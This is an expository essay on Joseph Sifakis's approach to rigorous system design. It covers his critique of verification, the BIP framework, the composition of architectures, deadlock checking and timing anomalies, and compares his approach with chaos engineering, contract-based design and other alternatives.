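# Joseph Sifakis's program for rigorous system design

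## Why Sifakis wants design at the centre of computing

Rigorous system design is a method for building computer systems that continuously interact with their surroundings, such as flight controllers, telephone networks and cars. Designers start from a list of requirements and work towards an implementation through a series of increasingly concrete models. At every step they record which requirements the design meets and which it may not. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis developed the method with his research group in Grenoble from the early 2000s. He argued for it in a 2011 article and described it in detail in a 2013 monograph.

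Sifakis studied electrical engineering in Athens, went to Grenoble in 1970 for graduate work in physics, and changed to computing there. He became known for model checking, in which software explores every state that a model of a system can reach to determine whether the model meets a stated requirement. His 1979 thesis contained the first results, and his student Jean-Pierre Queille built a working checker in 1982. That November he met Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, who had been working independently on the same problem. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award. In 1993 he founded Verimag, a laboratory for safety-critical systems, which he directed for 13 years according to the National Academy of Sciences. Lustre, a programming language from Verimag, became the basis of SCADE, the tool Airbus uses to develop safety-critical software.

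By the late 1990s Sifakis was losing faith in verification, the field he had helped to found. In *A Dialogue with Professor Joseph Sifakis about Concurrent Systems Specification and Verification*, a 2011 interview, he told Calude that he had felt an "increasing awareness that verification was hitting a wall" and expected only small improvements from then on. He left the steering committee of the field's main conference and started a research programme on embedded systems, the combined hardware and software inside phones, cars and medical devices. By his figures, more than 95% of the chips then in production went into such systems. In the same interview he called model checking a mature technology and named Intel, IBM and Microsoft among its users, but he doubted that it could ever cope with the kind of systems he now wanted to build.

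### Programs and systems

In *A vision for computer science*, Sifakis (2011) bases much of his case on the difference between a program and a system. A program computes a function: it takes an input, produces an output and stops. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a program, and it gives the same answer on a phone as on a mainframe, however long either takes. A system keeps running, like the lift controller he described in the interview with Calude, which responds to button presses for as long as the building is in use. Describing a system means relating whole histories of inputs to whole histories of outputs, and the same input history may allow more than one response. A system's correctness also depends on the hardware. If the command to stop the cabin comes half a second late, the lift stops in the wrong place even if the software computed the right command.

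The theory of computation, he argued, has little to offer here because it leaves out physical time and resources. Its models treat a computation as a finite sequence of steps, and complexity theory counts those steps but not the time each takes on a real chip. Sifakis (2013), in *Rigorous System Design*, observed that even real-time programming languages treat a deadline as just another external event, like hitting a wall. Someone who perfectly understood both a program and a processor would still have no theory for predicting how the program will behave on that processor.

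The dependence on hardware is the most important of these differences. Theorists already had ways to reason about processes that run forever and can behave in several ways, such as model checking, which Sifakis and his colleagues extended in the 1990s to models with clocks. But theorists lacked a way to get the right numbers for those models from the software and the machine together.

### What checking leaves out

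Correctness by checking means building something and then establishing that it is right, by testing a prototype or verifying a model. In the monograph, Sifakis grants that formal verification was one of the main breakthroughs in quality assurance for hardware and software, but explains why it is difficult to apply to systems.

A formal list of requirements should be sound, meaning that at least one possible system satisfies it, and complete, meaning that it constrains the system's behaviour tightly enough. Algorithms can test soundness for some specification languages, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. There is no technical criterion for completeness, so writing requirements "may be an endless game". Security is the worst case, because whoever writes the requirements must foresee every attack. Before anyone can check even a simple requirement, such as that a lift's doors stay closed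 while the cabin moves, an engineer has to translate it into a statement about which states of the controller may occur together.

The checker also needs a faithful model, meaning that every property of the model also holds for the real system. Tools can generate such models automatically for hardware, and for software written in a language with a precise meaning. Sifakis wrote in 2013 that engineers could not do this for hardware and software combined, even for a system as simple as a single node in a wireless sensor network, because too much depends on how the application, the operating software and the chip interact.

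Verification is also limited by the size of systems, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and twenty such components have 10²⁰. By storing sets of states as formulas instead of listing them, researchers had checked some systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states, but the exponential growth remained. Another approach is to verify the components one by one and infer that the whole is correct. This requires splitting a requirement on the whole into local requirements that together imply it, and Sifakis judged that attempts to do so had produced no significant breakthrough.

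Better algorithms and faster machines can reduce the third of these obstacles, but not the other two. Even an infinitely fast checker would still be comparing a possibly unfaithful model with a possibly incomplete list of requirements. The same two obstacles remain when a designer switches from checking to construction, because nobody will build in a property that nobody has thought to require. Sifakis concedes this, counting the difficulty of formalising requirements and the gap between hardware and software among the obstacles to his own method. He therefore offers accountability in place of absolute correctness, meaning that the designer can say at each step which requirements the design satisfies and which it may not.

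### The V-model and its rivals

Checking also sits at the end of the standard industrial procedure, the V-model. Down the left arm of the V, engineers break the requirements into smaller ones and assign them to components. Up the right arm they assemble the finished components and test the result. Sifakis has four complaints about it:

1. It presupposes that the engineers know all the requirements at the outset and understand them clearly.
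2. It runs from the top down, whereas real engineers hardly ever start from nothing. They modify an existing system and reuse its parts.
3. It takes for granted that correct components add up to a correct whole. Mutual exclusion, the guarantee that two tasks never use a shared resource at the same time, is a counterexample, since it is a property of the tasks' coordination and of no single task. Unforeseen interactions multiply exponentially as components come together, and engineers find themselves back on the left arm, redesigning.
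4. It relies mainly on checking.

Advocates of agile development, who build software in short rounds and revise the requirements as they go, would agree with the first two. Sifakis was not much impressed by agile methods and wrote that their main merit is their criticism of the V-model. That judgment is a little hasty, because his own process also runs from requirements to implementation and has to accommodate changing requirements.

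Sifakis found positive examples in chip design and aircraft controls. Chip designers had raised the complexity of their products almost ten-thousandfold since Intel's 80386 processor of the 1980s while keeping development times steady, and the makers of aircraft controls worked with comparable discipline. Both groups follow a fixed sequence of steps with tool support, and both rely on proven architectures and design rules for much of their products' correctness. Neither approach transfers directly to other systems, because chips consist of a few similar kinds of component running in step, and the methods for aircraft controls are too expensive for general use.

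### Two ways to engineer, and a car that needs both

Critical systems, such as flight controllers, are expensive because engineers deal with uncertainty by analysing the worst case and reserving memory and processor time for it in advance. Nobody can compute exactly how long a piece of code will take on a modern processor, so they use pessimistic upper estimates, and the resulting hardware may exceed the need by some orders of magnitude. They also install spares. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a unit do the same job so that one can fail without harm. This works only if the copies fail independently, so applying it to software means writing several different versions.

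Builders of telephone networks and web services do the opposite. They plan for the average case, allocate resources while the system runs, and accept that some users will get slow service or none when demand surges. Sifakis calls this best-effort engineering. It uses hardware efficiently but doesn't guarantee service during those surges, when users most need the guarantee.

A car contains both sorts of system. In 2013 a modern one had more than 50 electronic control units, small computers running functions that ranged from vital to merely convenient. Manufacturers put the functions on separate units linked by a network, so that a fault in the entertainment system could not take processor time away from the brakes. An unreliable network could still make the whole system unreliable, and every extra unit added cost and weight. Merging functions from different suppliers onto shared hardware is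 cheaper but removes the physical separation. Engineers who then reserve worst-case resources for every function waste hardware on non-critical ones such as the radio, while those who plan for the average case may leave the brakes without processor time when they need it. Aircraft and car makers had begun to standardise shared platforms, yet Sifakis judged that integrating systems of mixed criticality with guaranteed trustworthiness was "currently an unattainable goal". By trustworthiness he means that a system behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and disturbances from its surroundings.

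In the 2011 article he had already framed these difficulties as three "grand challenges". Joining computation to physics requires a theory that covers both the discrete steps of a program and the continuous change that engineers describe with differential equations. Building from components requires ways to assemble different kinds of parts so that the properties of the whole follow from those of the parts. His group created the modelling language BIP for this purpose. Adapting to uncertainty requires systems that reassign their resources as they run, so that critical tasks always come first.

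### A science of making things

Sifakis ties the challenges to a view of what sort of science computing is. Physicists and computer scientists both study dynamic systems, which in simplified form obey an equation X′ = f(X, Y), where X is the present state, Y the present input and X′ what comes next. For a weight on a spring, X′ is a rate of change, dX/dt. For Euclid's algorithm it is the pair of numbers after the next step. Sifakis puts the two side by side because each has a law. If k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass of the weight and x₀ the distance at which someone lets it go from rest, then at every later distance x and speed v

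½kx₀² = ½kx² + ½mv²,

which is the conservation of energy. The algorithm, started on the numbers x₀ and y₀, conserves something too: after every step,

GCD(x, y) = GCD(x₀, y₀).

A condition like this, which stays true after every step once it holds, is called an invariant. This one proves that the program's answer is correct if the program stops.

The two laws differ in scope. Conservation of energy holds for every spring and every other mechanical device, but the invariant belongs to one program. Each new program needs its own, and no tractable general method exists for finding it. An engineer can therefore design a bridge to meet its requirements by solving equations, while a software engineer usually cannot calculate a system from its logical requirements. Sifakis concludes that computer scientists, who study only artifacts, should focus on what he calls constructivity, the ability to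 build correct systems effectively. They already have algorithms, protocols and architectures that provide correctness "for (almost) free" when reused. The open problem was how to combine these solutions and predict the result, and he warned that failure to solve it would relegate computing to second-class status among the sciences.

Sifakis draws the contrast between computing and physics a little too sharply, since the weather obeys physical laws and still magnifies small disturbances, and bridge builders test their materials. But the contrast holds up well for small changes to buildings and software. Slightly stronger materials make a building slightly stronger, while even the smallest change can make working software fail, because software is a discrete system. In November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, traced a disruption of its service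 to a change of permissions in one database. The change caused the database to write multiple entries into a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads, which doubled the file's size (Krebs on Security, 2025).

Sifakis blamed three "syndromes" for most researchers' neglect of design, which he sees as the core of the discipline. Business as usual is the habit of keeping to established lines of research. Hype is the habit of announcing breakthroughs that theory or evidence rules out; his past examples include artificial intelligence, fifth-generation computers and program synthesis. The "nice theory" syndrome leads gifted people to frameworks that are mathematically clean but unconnected to real computing. He criticised practical work just as strongly, saying that committees had assembled modelling languages such as UML from so many unrelated constructs that nobody could build a useful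 theory on them.

Under the second heading, Sifakis proposed that a genuine scientific challenge should be well defined, plausible given known limits, and worth the resources it would consume. His own grand challenges meet these criteria to different degrees. Inferring the properties of a whole from its parts is a definite problem, and one can tell whether a proposed rule solves a given case. "Adaptivity" has no comparable way to tell when it has been achieved, and looks more like what he would call a vision.

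Sifakis recommended that computing courses include more control theory and electrical engineering, teach principles rather than facts that students can look up later, and be candid about what the theory of computing assumes away. Brooker and Desai made a related complaint in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), writing that even graduates of top universities arrive at Amazon's cloud-computing business with little training in basic formal reasoning.

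### Design or experiment

Most builders of the largest systems of the time did without a method of this kind. In the monograph Sifakis quotes the science publisher Timo Hannay, who wrote that online companies "don't anguish over how to design their Web sites". They show different versions to different groups of users and keep whichever does better. Sifakis found it "epistemologically absurd" to treat a world that people had made as a given reality and look for its laws. No law as simple as the parabola of a thrown stone describes how a program runs. His more practical objection was that experiments can optimise a system but cannot make it trustworthy. Speed and cost are quantities, so an engineer can adjust a parameter, measure the result, and adjust again. Trustworthiness, in his account, depends on which states a system can reach. Each state is either acceptable or not, and a small change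 can destroy a safety property altogether.

This objection is plainly right about the comparison of two web pages. But *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a different kind of experiment that engineers at Netflix were running. A program called Chaos Monkey randomly picks machines that are serving customers and switches them off, during working hours so that staff can respond. Larger exercises simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres. The engineers measure how many customers start a video each second, which follows a regular daily curve. In one example, they would make the service that remembers a viewer's place in a film fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and predict that both groups will keep starting videos at about the same rate. If the rates differ, they have found a weakness.

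These experiments test whether a service survives hardware failures and disturbances, which is trustworthiness by Sifakis's own definition, not parameter tuning. They also find faults that exist only between components. In one case from Netflix, an overloaded server responded slowly, a client kept adding its requests to a queue with no limit, and the client ran out of memory. Sifakis says the V-model misses this kind of unforeseen interaction. The experiments also changed the designs. Basiri and colleagues report that all engineers at the company came to plan routinely for the failure of individual machines.

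They also had a reason for not starting from specifications. Netflix engineers changed the running system hundreds of times a day, and the specifications of large distributed systems are incomplete and too numerous to combine. Sifakis had made the point about incompleteness himself. In his 2014 essay *Toward a System Design Science*, he allowed that customers often cannot say what they want from a system and that building prototypes for them to try could help to find out. So he accepted experiment at both ends of the process, in discovering requirements and in choosing the cheapest adequate hardware.

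The remaining disagreement is over one premise, that trustworthiness does not come in degrees. Google's engineers reject it. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how Google runs its services, treats risk as a continuum and perfect reliability as a waste of money. A service with a target of 99.99% that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail 250 of them. If the service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and an improvement that costs more is not worth making. This reasoning is hard to dispute for requests that a user can simply repeat. But the chapter also compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. Profile pictures may sometimes fail to appear, or one user may see another's private contacts. For the second fault, Google considers it appropriate to take down the whole service while engineers find the cause, rather than allow a set number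 of leaks a day.

The premise is therefore false for availability and close to true for privacy, and at least one large operator, Amazon, divides its work roughly along that line. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon ran 733 fault-injection experiments on its retail site before a single sales event in 2024. When its engineers changed the consistency guarantees of the storage service S3, they model-checked the new protocol's design and removed several errors early in development. They reserve full mathematical proof for places where even one failure would be unacceptable, such as the boundary between a customer's virtual machine and the computer that hosts it. Some failures fit neither treatment. For example, a brief overload can leave a service unable to recover, with clients constantly retrying, until the load falls far below normal. The engineers have turned to simulation to understand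 these cases.

Sifakis could also give up the premise and keep much of his conclusion. Suppose that safety is a matter of degree, and that an aircraft system is required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a trial long enough to confirm the figure is infeasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini revisit their study of this problem after twenty years and find that the most critical software is still not usually shown to meet such requirements. Both testing and arguments from good engineering practice are on their list of means that often fall short before a system enters service. Even a careful design process can therefore supply the missing evidence only if its rules guarantee something that an outsider can verify.

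## Building a model from components that stay correct together

Sifakis builds the method on four principles. The first is separation of concerns, which means that designers settle what the software should do before they consider the processors, memory and time it will need. The second is component-based construction, in which they assemble the software from reusable parts and describe the coordination of the parts separately from the parts themselves. The third is semantic coherency, which requires every language they use to have a precise meaning and a translation into one common host language. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an analysis of one description holds for the next. The fourth is correctness by construction. Designers enforce a property by applying a coordination scheme already proved correct, and they test mainly to validate the design process rather than to find bugs.

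The first half of the process leads from the requirements to a model of the application software that does not yet include hardware. Tools help least at the start, when a person has to write the software, which Sifakis says takes "a good deal of creativity and skills". The method mainly changes the form in which people write it. He recommends describing a system as states and transitions between them, because general-purpose languages such as Java make coordination awkward.

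Bliudze (2023), who helped develop BIP, illustrated the problem in a lecture with two short processes that have to keep in step. Each performs three computations, separated by four commands that free or take semaphores, which are counters that programs use to signal one another. The first process frees one semaphore and then takes another, while the second takes one before freeing another. If the semaphores start empty and a programmer swaps the first two commands in the first process, each process waits forever for the other's signal, although the code of each looks reasonable by itself.

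### Behaviour, interaction, priority

In BIP, designers write the coordination outside the components, in two layers above them. The components form the bottom layer, called behaviour. Each component has states, ports (named actions that other components can join) and transitions labelled with those ports. A simple task might have the states *asleep* and *working*, with a port *begin* that leads from *asleep* to *working* and a port *finish* that leads back. A lock might have the states *free* and *taken* and the ports *take* and *release*.

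The second layer is a list of permitted interactions, which are sets of ports that fire together. An interaction can occur when every component with a port in it is ready, and all other components keep their current state. If the only listed interaction containing task 1's *begin* is {begin₁, take}, the task can start work only as the lock passes from free to taken. BIP has two basic patterns of interaction. In a rendezvous, all participants must be ready. In a broadcast, a sender may act alone or with whichever receivers are ready, so for a sender s and receivers r₁ and r₂ the list contains {s}, {s, r₁}, {s, r₂} and {s, r₁, r₂}.

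Priorities, the top layer, determine which of the interactions possible at the same moment can occur. The notation a ≺ b means that a can occur only when b cannot. In the broadcast, a designer can rank larger interactions above smaller ones, so that no ready receiver misses the message. Scheduling policies can also be expressed as priorities. Priorities cannot cause a deadlock, because the ranking has no cycles. Whenever some interactions are possible, at least one of them has no possible interaction ranked above it and can go ahead.

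### How expressive the glue is

BIP's glue consists of interactions and priorities. Bliudze and Sifakis (2008), in *A Notion of Glue Expressiveness for Component-Based Systems*, compared it with other ways of coordinating components. They defined a glue operator as a set of rules, each of which lets an interaction occur if certain ports are ready and, in some rules, certain others are not. The operators have no memory and can only restrict what the components do. Bliudze and Sifakis concluded that BIP's glue is as expressive as the set of all such operators, which is the most expressive glue possible. In the monograph, Sifakis added that this no longer holds if a designer drops either interactions or priorities. CCS and CSP, two older theories of communicating processes, have only rules that require ports to be ready, so they cannot express "a only if b is impossible". Bliudze and Sifakis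 found that adding coordinating components does not remove this limitation.

The claim that BIP matches the most expressive glue is false. In *A Note on the Expressiveness of BIP*, Baranov and Bliudze (2016) traced it to an erroneous proposition in the 2008 paper, which Bliudze had co-written. Their counterexample uses one component and two rules: p may occur only if r is impossible, and r may occur only if p is impossible. When the component could do either, the rules forbid both and the component is stuck. BIP cannot reproduce this because its priorities never cause a deadlock. BIP can express every operator whose blocking relations contain no cycle, though it may need several layers of glue. If the longest chain of blocking has length d, then d + 1 layers are enough.

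Designers lose little from the missing operators, because these are the ones that can bring a working system to a halt. The extra layers are a bigger problem, because Sifakis requires a component framework to allow flattening, the replacement of nested layers of glue by a single equivalent layer. He criticizes older theories for not allowing it, but Baranov and Bliudze show that standard BIP fails this requirement too. Its priorities can refer only to interactions on the permitted list, so if r may occur only together with another port, a designer cannot block p whenever a component is ready for r alone. Relaxing the rules for priorities restores full expressiveness in one layer, but priorities can then cause deadlocks.

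The finding that priorities add something essential has held up better. *Revisiting Glue Expressiveness in Component-Based Systems* reports a related result for a calculus that extends BIP. The calculus is Turing-complete with BIP's glue, meaning that it can express any computation, but it is not Turing-complete without priorities.

### Translating a program into BIP

Engineers on one project rarely agree on one language. Control engineers may write in Lustre or Simulink and programmers of sensor networks in nesC, and the BIP toolset has translators for all three. The monograph demonstrates the principle on a Lustre program of one line:

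Y = X + pre(Y)

X is a stream of input numbers, Y is the stream of outputs, and pre(Y) is the previous output, which starts at 0. The program computes a running sum, so the inputs 1, 2, 3 give the outputs 1, 3, 6.

The translator first turns each part of the program, here an adder and a delay that remembers the last output, into a BIP component. It turns the connections that carried numbers between them into interactions. It then adds two rendezvous to keep the components in step, which a Lustre programmer never has to specify because it is built into the language. One rendezvous, *str*, starts a cycle in both components at once, and the other, *cmp*, completes it. In the third cycle, the delay supplies 3, the adder adds the input 3 and outputs 6, and the delay stores the 6 for the next cycle. Other source languages may also need an execution engine, a component that runs the translated parts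 in the right order.

Because the translation keeps the program's structure, the BIP model grows only in proportion to the program's size, and developers can recognise their own work in it. Models of physical equipment are harder to translate. For example, a one-line equation, y(t) = x(t − 1), describes a signal that arrives one time unit late. If the signal is binary and changes at most once per time unit, an automaton with four states and a clock can represent the delay. If the signal can change more often, the automaton needs more states and clocks, in proportion to the number of changes.

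### Architectures and the lock

For correctness by construction, Sifakis concentrates on invariants and freedom from deadlock. He held that most trustworthiness requirements are combinations of these two, and that preserving other kinds of properties, including quantitative ones, was far beyond the state of the art. Invariants are easier to preserve because glue only restricts components, so any condition a component maintains alone still holds when it is combined with others. But components that are each free from deadlock can still deadlock when combined, as the two processes with swapped semaphore commands do.

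An architecture is an operator A that turns components C₁, …, Cₙ into a composite component:

A[C₁, …, Cₙ] = gl(C₁, …, Cₙ, D)

Here gl is a glue operator and D is a set of additional components that do the coordinating. The definition sets three conditions:

1. The composite has the architecture's characteristic property, such as mutual exclusion.
2. Every invariant of every Cᵢ is still an invariant of the composite.
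3. If all the Cᵢ are free from deadlock, the composite is too.

As an illustration, take n of the tasks described above, all asleep, and let D be a single free lock. The glue permits {beginᵢ, take} and {finishᵢ, release} for each task i, and nothing else. Call the stretch of work that needs the lock the critical section. Let w be the number of tasks in it and f the number of free locks. At the start w = 0 and f = 1. Every *begin* raises w by one and lowers f by one, and every *finish* does the reverse, so the system has the invariant

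w + f = 1.

Since f is never negative, w is never more than 1, which is mutual exclusion. The system can reach only n + 1 states: either all tasks are asleep, or exactly one of the n is working. Without the lock, each task could be asleep or working regardless of the others, giving 2ⁿ states. For ten tasks, the lock reduces the number of states from 1,024 to 11. None of these is a deadlock, because any task can begin when the lock is free, and the task holding the lock can finish when it is taken. The proof is no longer for ten thousand tasks than for two, so it avoids the exponential growth that limits verification.

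Sifakis proposed a repository of architectures like this one, each with an executable model, a proof and performance figures. Many coordination algorithms have been published, but he observed that they often leave out operational details, so a proof of the principle does not guarantee that a particular implementation is correct.

### Combining architectures

Most systems need several architectures at once, and architectures that work separately can fail when combined. For example, one rule might let task 1 enter its critical section only after task 2 has been in, while a second rule lets task 2 enter only after task 1 has. Either rule alone lets one task go first and the other follow, but if both apply, neither task can ever enter.

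The monograph addresses this by arranging the architectures for a given set of components in a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound. The architecture that imposes no constraints is at the top. The bottom stands for all constraints that lead to deadlock. The combination A₁ ⊕ A₂ is the greatest lower bound of A₁ and A₂, the most permissive architecture at least as strict as both. If this is the bottom, as it is for the two rules about tasks, the combination does not exist. Sifakis calls this a theoretical solution. It defines what designers are looking for without establishing whether they will find it.

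In *A general framework for architecture composability*, Attie, Baranov, Sifakis and colleagues (2015) made the operation ⊕ concrete. The combined system permits an interaction only if each architecture permits the part that involves that architecture's ports. They proved that if A₁ enforces one safety property and A₂ another, then A₁ ⊕ A₂ enforces both. Deleting A₂'s coordinating components from any run of the combined system leaves a run that A₁ alone would permit, so the run never enters a state that A₁ excludes. The same holds with the roles reversed. For example, if each pair of three tasks has its own lock, all three tasks exclude one another. Ten tasks would need 45 such locks, so the paper also arranges locks in a tree, which needs only nine.

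The theorem does not rule out deadlock, since a system that has stopped in a safe state violates no safety property. Attie and colleagues found this in a model of a lift that serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and holds two passengers. One architecture prevents the cabin from moving with its doors open. Another makes it open its doors after each stop before it leaves. A third makes a full cabin ignore calls from outside. These three work together, but adding a fourth, which gives requests from floor 2 priority over all others, means the lift can get stuck. If someone on floor 2 calls a full cabin, it arrives there but may not stop because it is full. It may not go down because the call has priority, and it cannot go up because there is no higher floor.

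A deadlock-checking tool found the problem, and the model worked again without the third architecture. The mistake was in the requirements, which contradicted each other about what the lift should do when the cabin was full and there was a call from the top floor. This method of composition revealed the contradiction before anyone built the lift, though no such method can determine which instruction the building's owner would prefer.

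Attie and colleagues also treat liveness, the requirement that something useful eventually happens. Unlike safety, which in this theory follows from the construction, liveness must still be checked. Each coordinating component must keep acting unless it is in a state its designer has marked as idle. The combination is live if the whole system is free from deadlock and every pair of architectures passes a test of non-interference. Testing pairs avoids exploring the joint states of all the coordinators, but each test still covers all the components that the architectures coordinate, so the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of those components.

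### Finding deadlocks without listing states

The group's checking tool for BIP models, D-Finder, is designed to avoid that problem. Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues (2009) describe in *D-Finder* how the tool uses invariants to rule out possible deadlocks. For each component, it computes a condition that holds in every state the component can reach, and perhaps in some that it cannot. It then computes conditions that link the states of several components, and checks whether any state of the system satisfies all these conditions but allows no interaction, which would make it a deadlock. If there is no such state, the system is free from deadlock. Otherwise, the tool looks for stronger invariants to exclude the states it found. Any state that remains may still be a false alarm, because the system may never reach it.

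The linking conditions come from what *Compositional verification for component-based systems and application* calls traps. A trap is a set of local states such that every interaction that leaves one of them enters another. Once the system is in one of these states, it always remains in at least one of them.

In the lock example, the system would stop if the lock were taken but no task were working, or if the lock were free but every task were already working. Examining the components one at a time excludes neither situation. But "lock free, task 1 working, …, task n working" is a trap, because a *begin* moves the system from the first of these states to one of the others and a *finish* moves it back. The lock is free at the start, so at least one of the states always holds, which excludes the first situation. The trap "lock taken, task 1 asleep, …, task n asleep" excludes the second. Checking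 these two conditions avoids a search through 2ⁿ combinations.

According to Sifakis, D-Finder can run exponentially faster on standard benchmarks than tools that examine the system as a whole, such as the model checker NuSMV. Verimag compared D-Finder with NuSMV and another model checker, Spin, with a one-hour limit, on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which philosophers at a round table each need two forks, which they share with their neighbours. The problem suits the method because the philosophers are identical and deal only with their neighbours. A large speed-up there is good evidence that invariants can avoid exponential growth in regular systems, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a car, whose components have little in common. The published method also covered only models whose components exchange no data, which excludes even the running-sum program.

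The group later adapted the check to run while the designer is still adding interactions to a model (Bensalem, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009, *Incremental Component-based Construction and Deadlock Checking*). The tool can then find errors at the step that introduces them and reuse invariants it has already computed.

### Contracts as a rival

D-Finder works up from the components. The best-known way to work down from a requirement on the whole system is assume/guarantee reasoning. An engineer splits the requirement into one guarantee per component, which the component must meet as long as its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption. This is the approach that Sifakis judged had produced no significant breakthrough.

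Sifakis's evidence is narrower than his verdict on assume/guarantee reasoning, because the work he cites, by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, evaluates *automated* assume/guarantee reasoning. Later in the same monograph, he remarks that researchers usually prove distributed algorithms and protocols correct by assume/guarantee reasoning. So the approach evidently works when an expert finds the split by hand, and his objection is strongest against tools meant to find it for an existing system.

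In contract-based design, engineers agree on a written contract for each component, consisting of an assumption and a guarantee, before anyone builds it. A supplier can later replace the component with any other that assumes no more and guarantees no less. *Contracts for System Design* (2018), by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, presents contracts as "orthogonal" to existing design methods, a complement that supports verification, refinement and even synthesis. Thomas Henzinger, one of its ten authors, had written with Sifakis on the design of embedded systems in 2007.

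Contracts suit an industry such as car-making, in which separate companies supply the functions and may not want to show each other their code. They also meet part of Sifakis's objection, because engineers who write down how a requirement is split among components can check the split. But he considered finding the split the main obstacle, and contracts do not make that easier. Contracts also do not coordinate the components. A supplier can promise that a task will enter its critical section only while it holds the lock, but the system still needs a lock and a proof that the lock works. An architecture provides both, and spares engineers from splitting the requirement, if someone has already solved that requirement with an architecture. Engineers still have to split other requirements themselves, and a contract is a sensible place to record the result.

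## Turning the model into running code, and what the trials showed

The second half of the process begins with a BIP model of the application software and ends with code for a particular machine. The first transformation adds the machine's processors, memory and timing to the model. If the system will run on several computers, a second transformation replaces joint actions with messages. A code generator then produces C or C++. Tools automate most of this, but the designer chooses the hardware and decides where each part of the software runs.

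### Adding the machine

The designer gives the tool a model of the hardware and a mapping that assigns each software component to a processor, each piece of data to a memory and each interaction to a path or protocol on the hardware. The designer also chooses the rules for how components take turns using a processor or connection. The tool breaks the software's actions into operations that the hardware can perform, adds the waiting caused by shared resources, and labels each operation with the time, memory or energy it needs.

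In *Rigorous System Level Modeling and Analysis of Mixed HW/SW Systems*, Bourgos, Basu and colleagues (2011) obtained one BIP model of software and hardware together for two video decoders on a multicore platform called MPARM. Engineers can simulate the model to check both what the decoders do and what resources they use. Designers choose how to map software onto hardware largely by experiment, changing the number of processors or the scheduling rule and evaluating the model again. Early decisions can rule out good mappings. Sifakis gives the example of an encoder written in plain C, which is hard to spread over several processors, whereas a data-flow language shows which parts can run in parallel.

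The combined model contains the software's own variables and resource variables such as clocks and free memory. Every action updates both kinds. Some constraints on the resource variables, such as deadlines, come from the user, and others, such as execution times, come from the hardware. Suppose two of the tasks that share a lock are ready at time 0 and must both finish within 10 milliseconds. A processor that needs 4 milliseconds per task finishes the second at 8 milliseconds, but one that needs 6 cannot finish it before 12. At time 10, the model of the slower processor is stuck because the second task still has work left and the clock cannot advance past the deadline. A missed deadline therefore appears in the model as a deadlock, although in the real system time would continue and the task would finish late.

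Such an analysis is only as good as its model, and the modelling methods that Sifakis surveyed in 2013 were inadequate. Queueing theory, the usual mathematics of waiting for shared resources, ignores the values of data and choices that depend on them. Engineers wrote more detailed models in languages such as SystemC, but those languages lacked a precise meaning, so nobody could establish that the models were faithful.

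### Why execution time is uncertain

The time even a simple instruction takes depends on where its data are stored. A processor reads quickly from its cache, a small memory close to it, and much more slowly from main memory. It also starts on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, and the work is wasted if the program does not. Manufacturing errors and ageing add further variation.

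In the 2011 article Sifakis wrote that an instruction's worst-case execution time may be a hundred times its best case, while the 2013 monograph gives a ratio of ten. Both figures are best read as orders of magnitude, since the ratio depends on the processor and the program. Designers also have to rely on an upper estimate of the worst case, which a timing tool produces by modelling the processor's caches and pipelines and analysing the program without running it. According to the monograph, this estimate may be many orders of magnitude too high.

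### How a faster job can miss a deadline

A system that is safe with worst-case times may be unsafe when it runs faster, so designers can't rely on checking only the worst case. Sifakis states this precisely using a function φ that gives the amount of a resource, here time, that each action needs. If φ = 0, the machine is infinitely fast and the model is ideal, limited only by the user's constraints. An implementation is safe if every sequence of actions it can execute is also possible in the ideal model. A timing anomaly occurs when an implementation is safe for φ but unsafe for some smaller φ′.

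In this invented example, four jobs share two processors. Job A runs on processor 1, and then job B needs processor 2 for 4 units of time. Job C is ready at time 3 and needs processor 2 for 3 units, and then job D needs processor 1 for 5 units. Processor 2 runs whichever job is ready first.

| Job | Processor | If A takes 4 | If A takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 to 10 | 2 to 6 |
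| C | 2 | 3 to 6 | 6 to 9 |
| D | 1 | 6 to 11 | 9 to 14 |

The system meets a deadline of 12 when A is slow but misses it when A is fast. When A is fast, B reaches processor 2 before C does, and the longest job, D, has to wait for C. An engineer who tested only A's slowest case would have approved the design.

The anomaly disappears if the designer fixes the order on processor 2 as C, then B. The whole schedule then ends at 11 whether A takes 4 units or 2. With a fixed order, each job starts as soon as it is ready and the jobs before it have finished, so shortening one job cannot delay another. The monograph reports a general result of this kind from Sifakis's group: in deterministic models, safety at one speed guarantees safety at higher speeds. But when A takes 2 units, the fixed order leaves processor 2 idle until time 3 while B waits, and B finishes at 10 instead of 6.

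### Fixed schedules or adaptive ones

Hermann Kopetz and Edward Lee, computer scientists who work on real-time systems, think that tradeoff is worthwhile. In Kopetz's time-triggered architecture, tasks start and messages travel at clock times that designers fix in advance. The monograph acknowledges that such techniques guarantee correct timing by construction on dedicated platforms. Lee has argued that timing should be part of what a program means, and that processors should be designed to make it repeatable.

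In 2011 Sifakis had dismissed enforced determinism, saying "I do not believe that this is a realistic and viable approach." He objected that it seriously reduces performance and requires programmers to write software differently. The second objection is weak coming from him, since BIP also requires this. The performance objection is stronger, as B's idle wait illustrates, but how much it matters depends on how much of a system has to be deterministic.

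Sifakis proposed an adaptive controller instead. While the system runs, the controller estimates quantities such as execution times, chooses an objective that the current state allows, and plans how to reach it. Critical tasks get resources first and best-effort tasks share the remainder, so designers don't have to reserve worst-case resources for every task. But Sifakis assumes that the shared resources are "predictably sufficient" for the critical tasks, so designers still need a trustworthy upper bound on what those tasks use. Giving critical tasks priority over best-effort work also does not prevent timing anomalies among the critical tasks.

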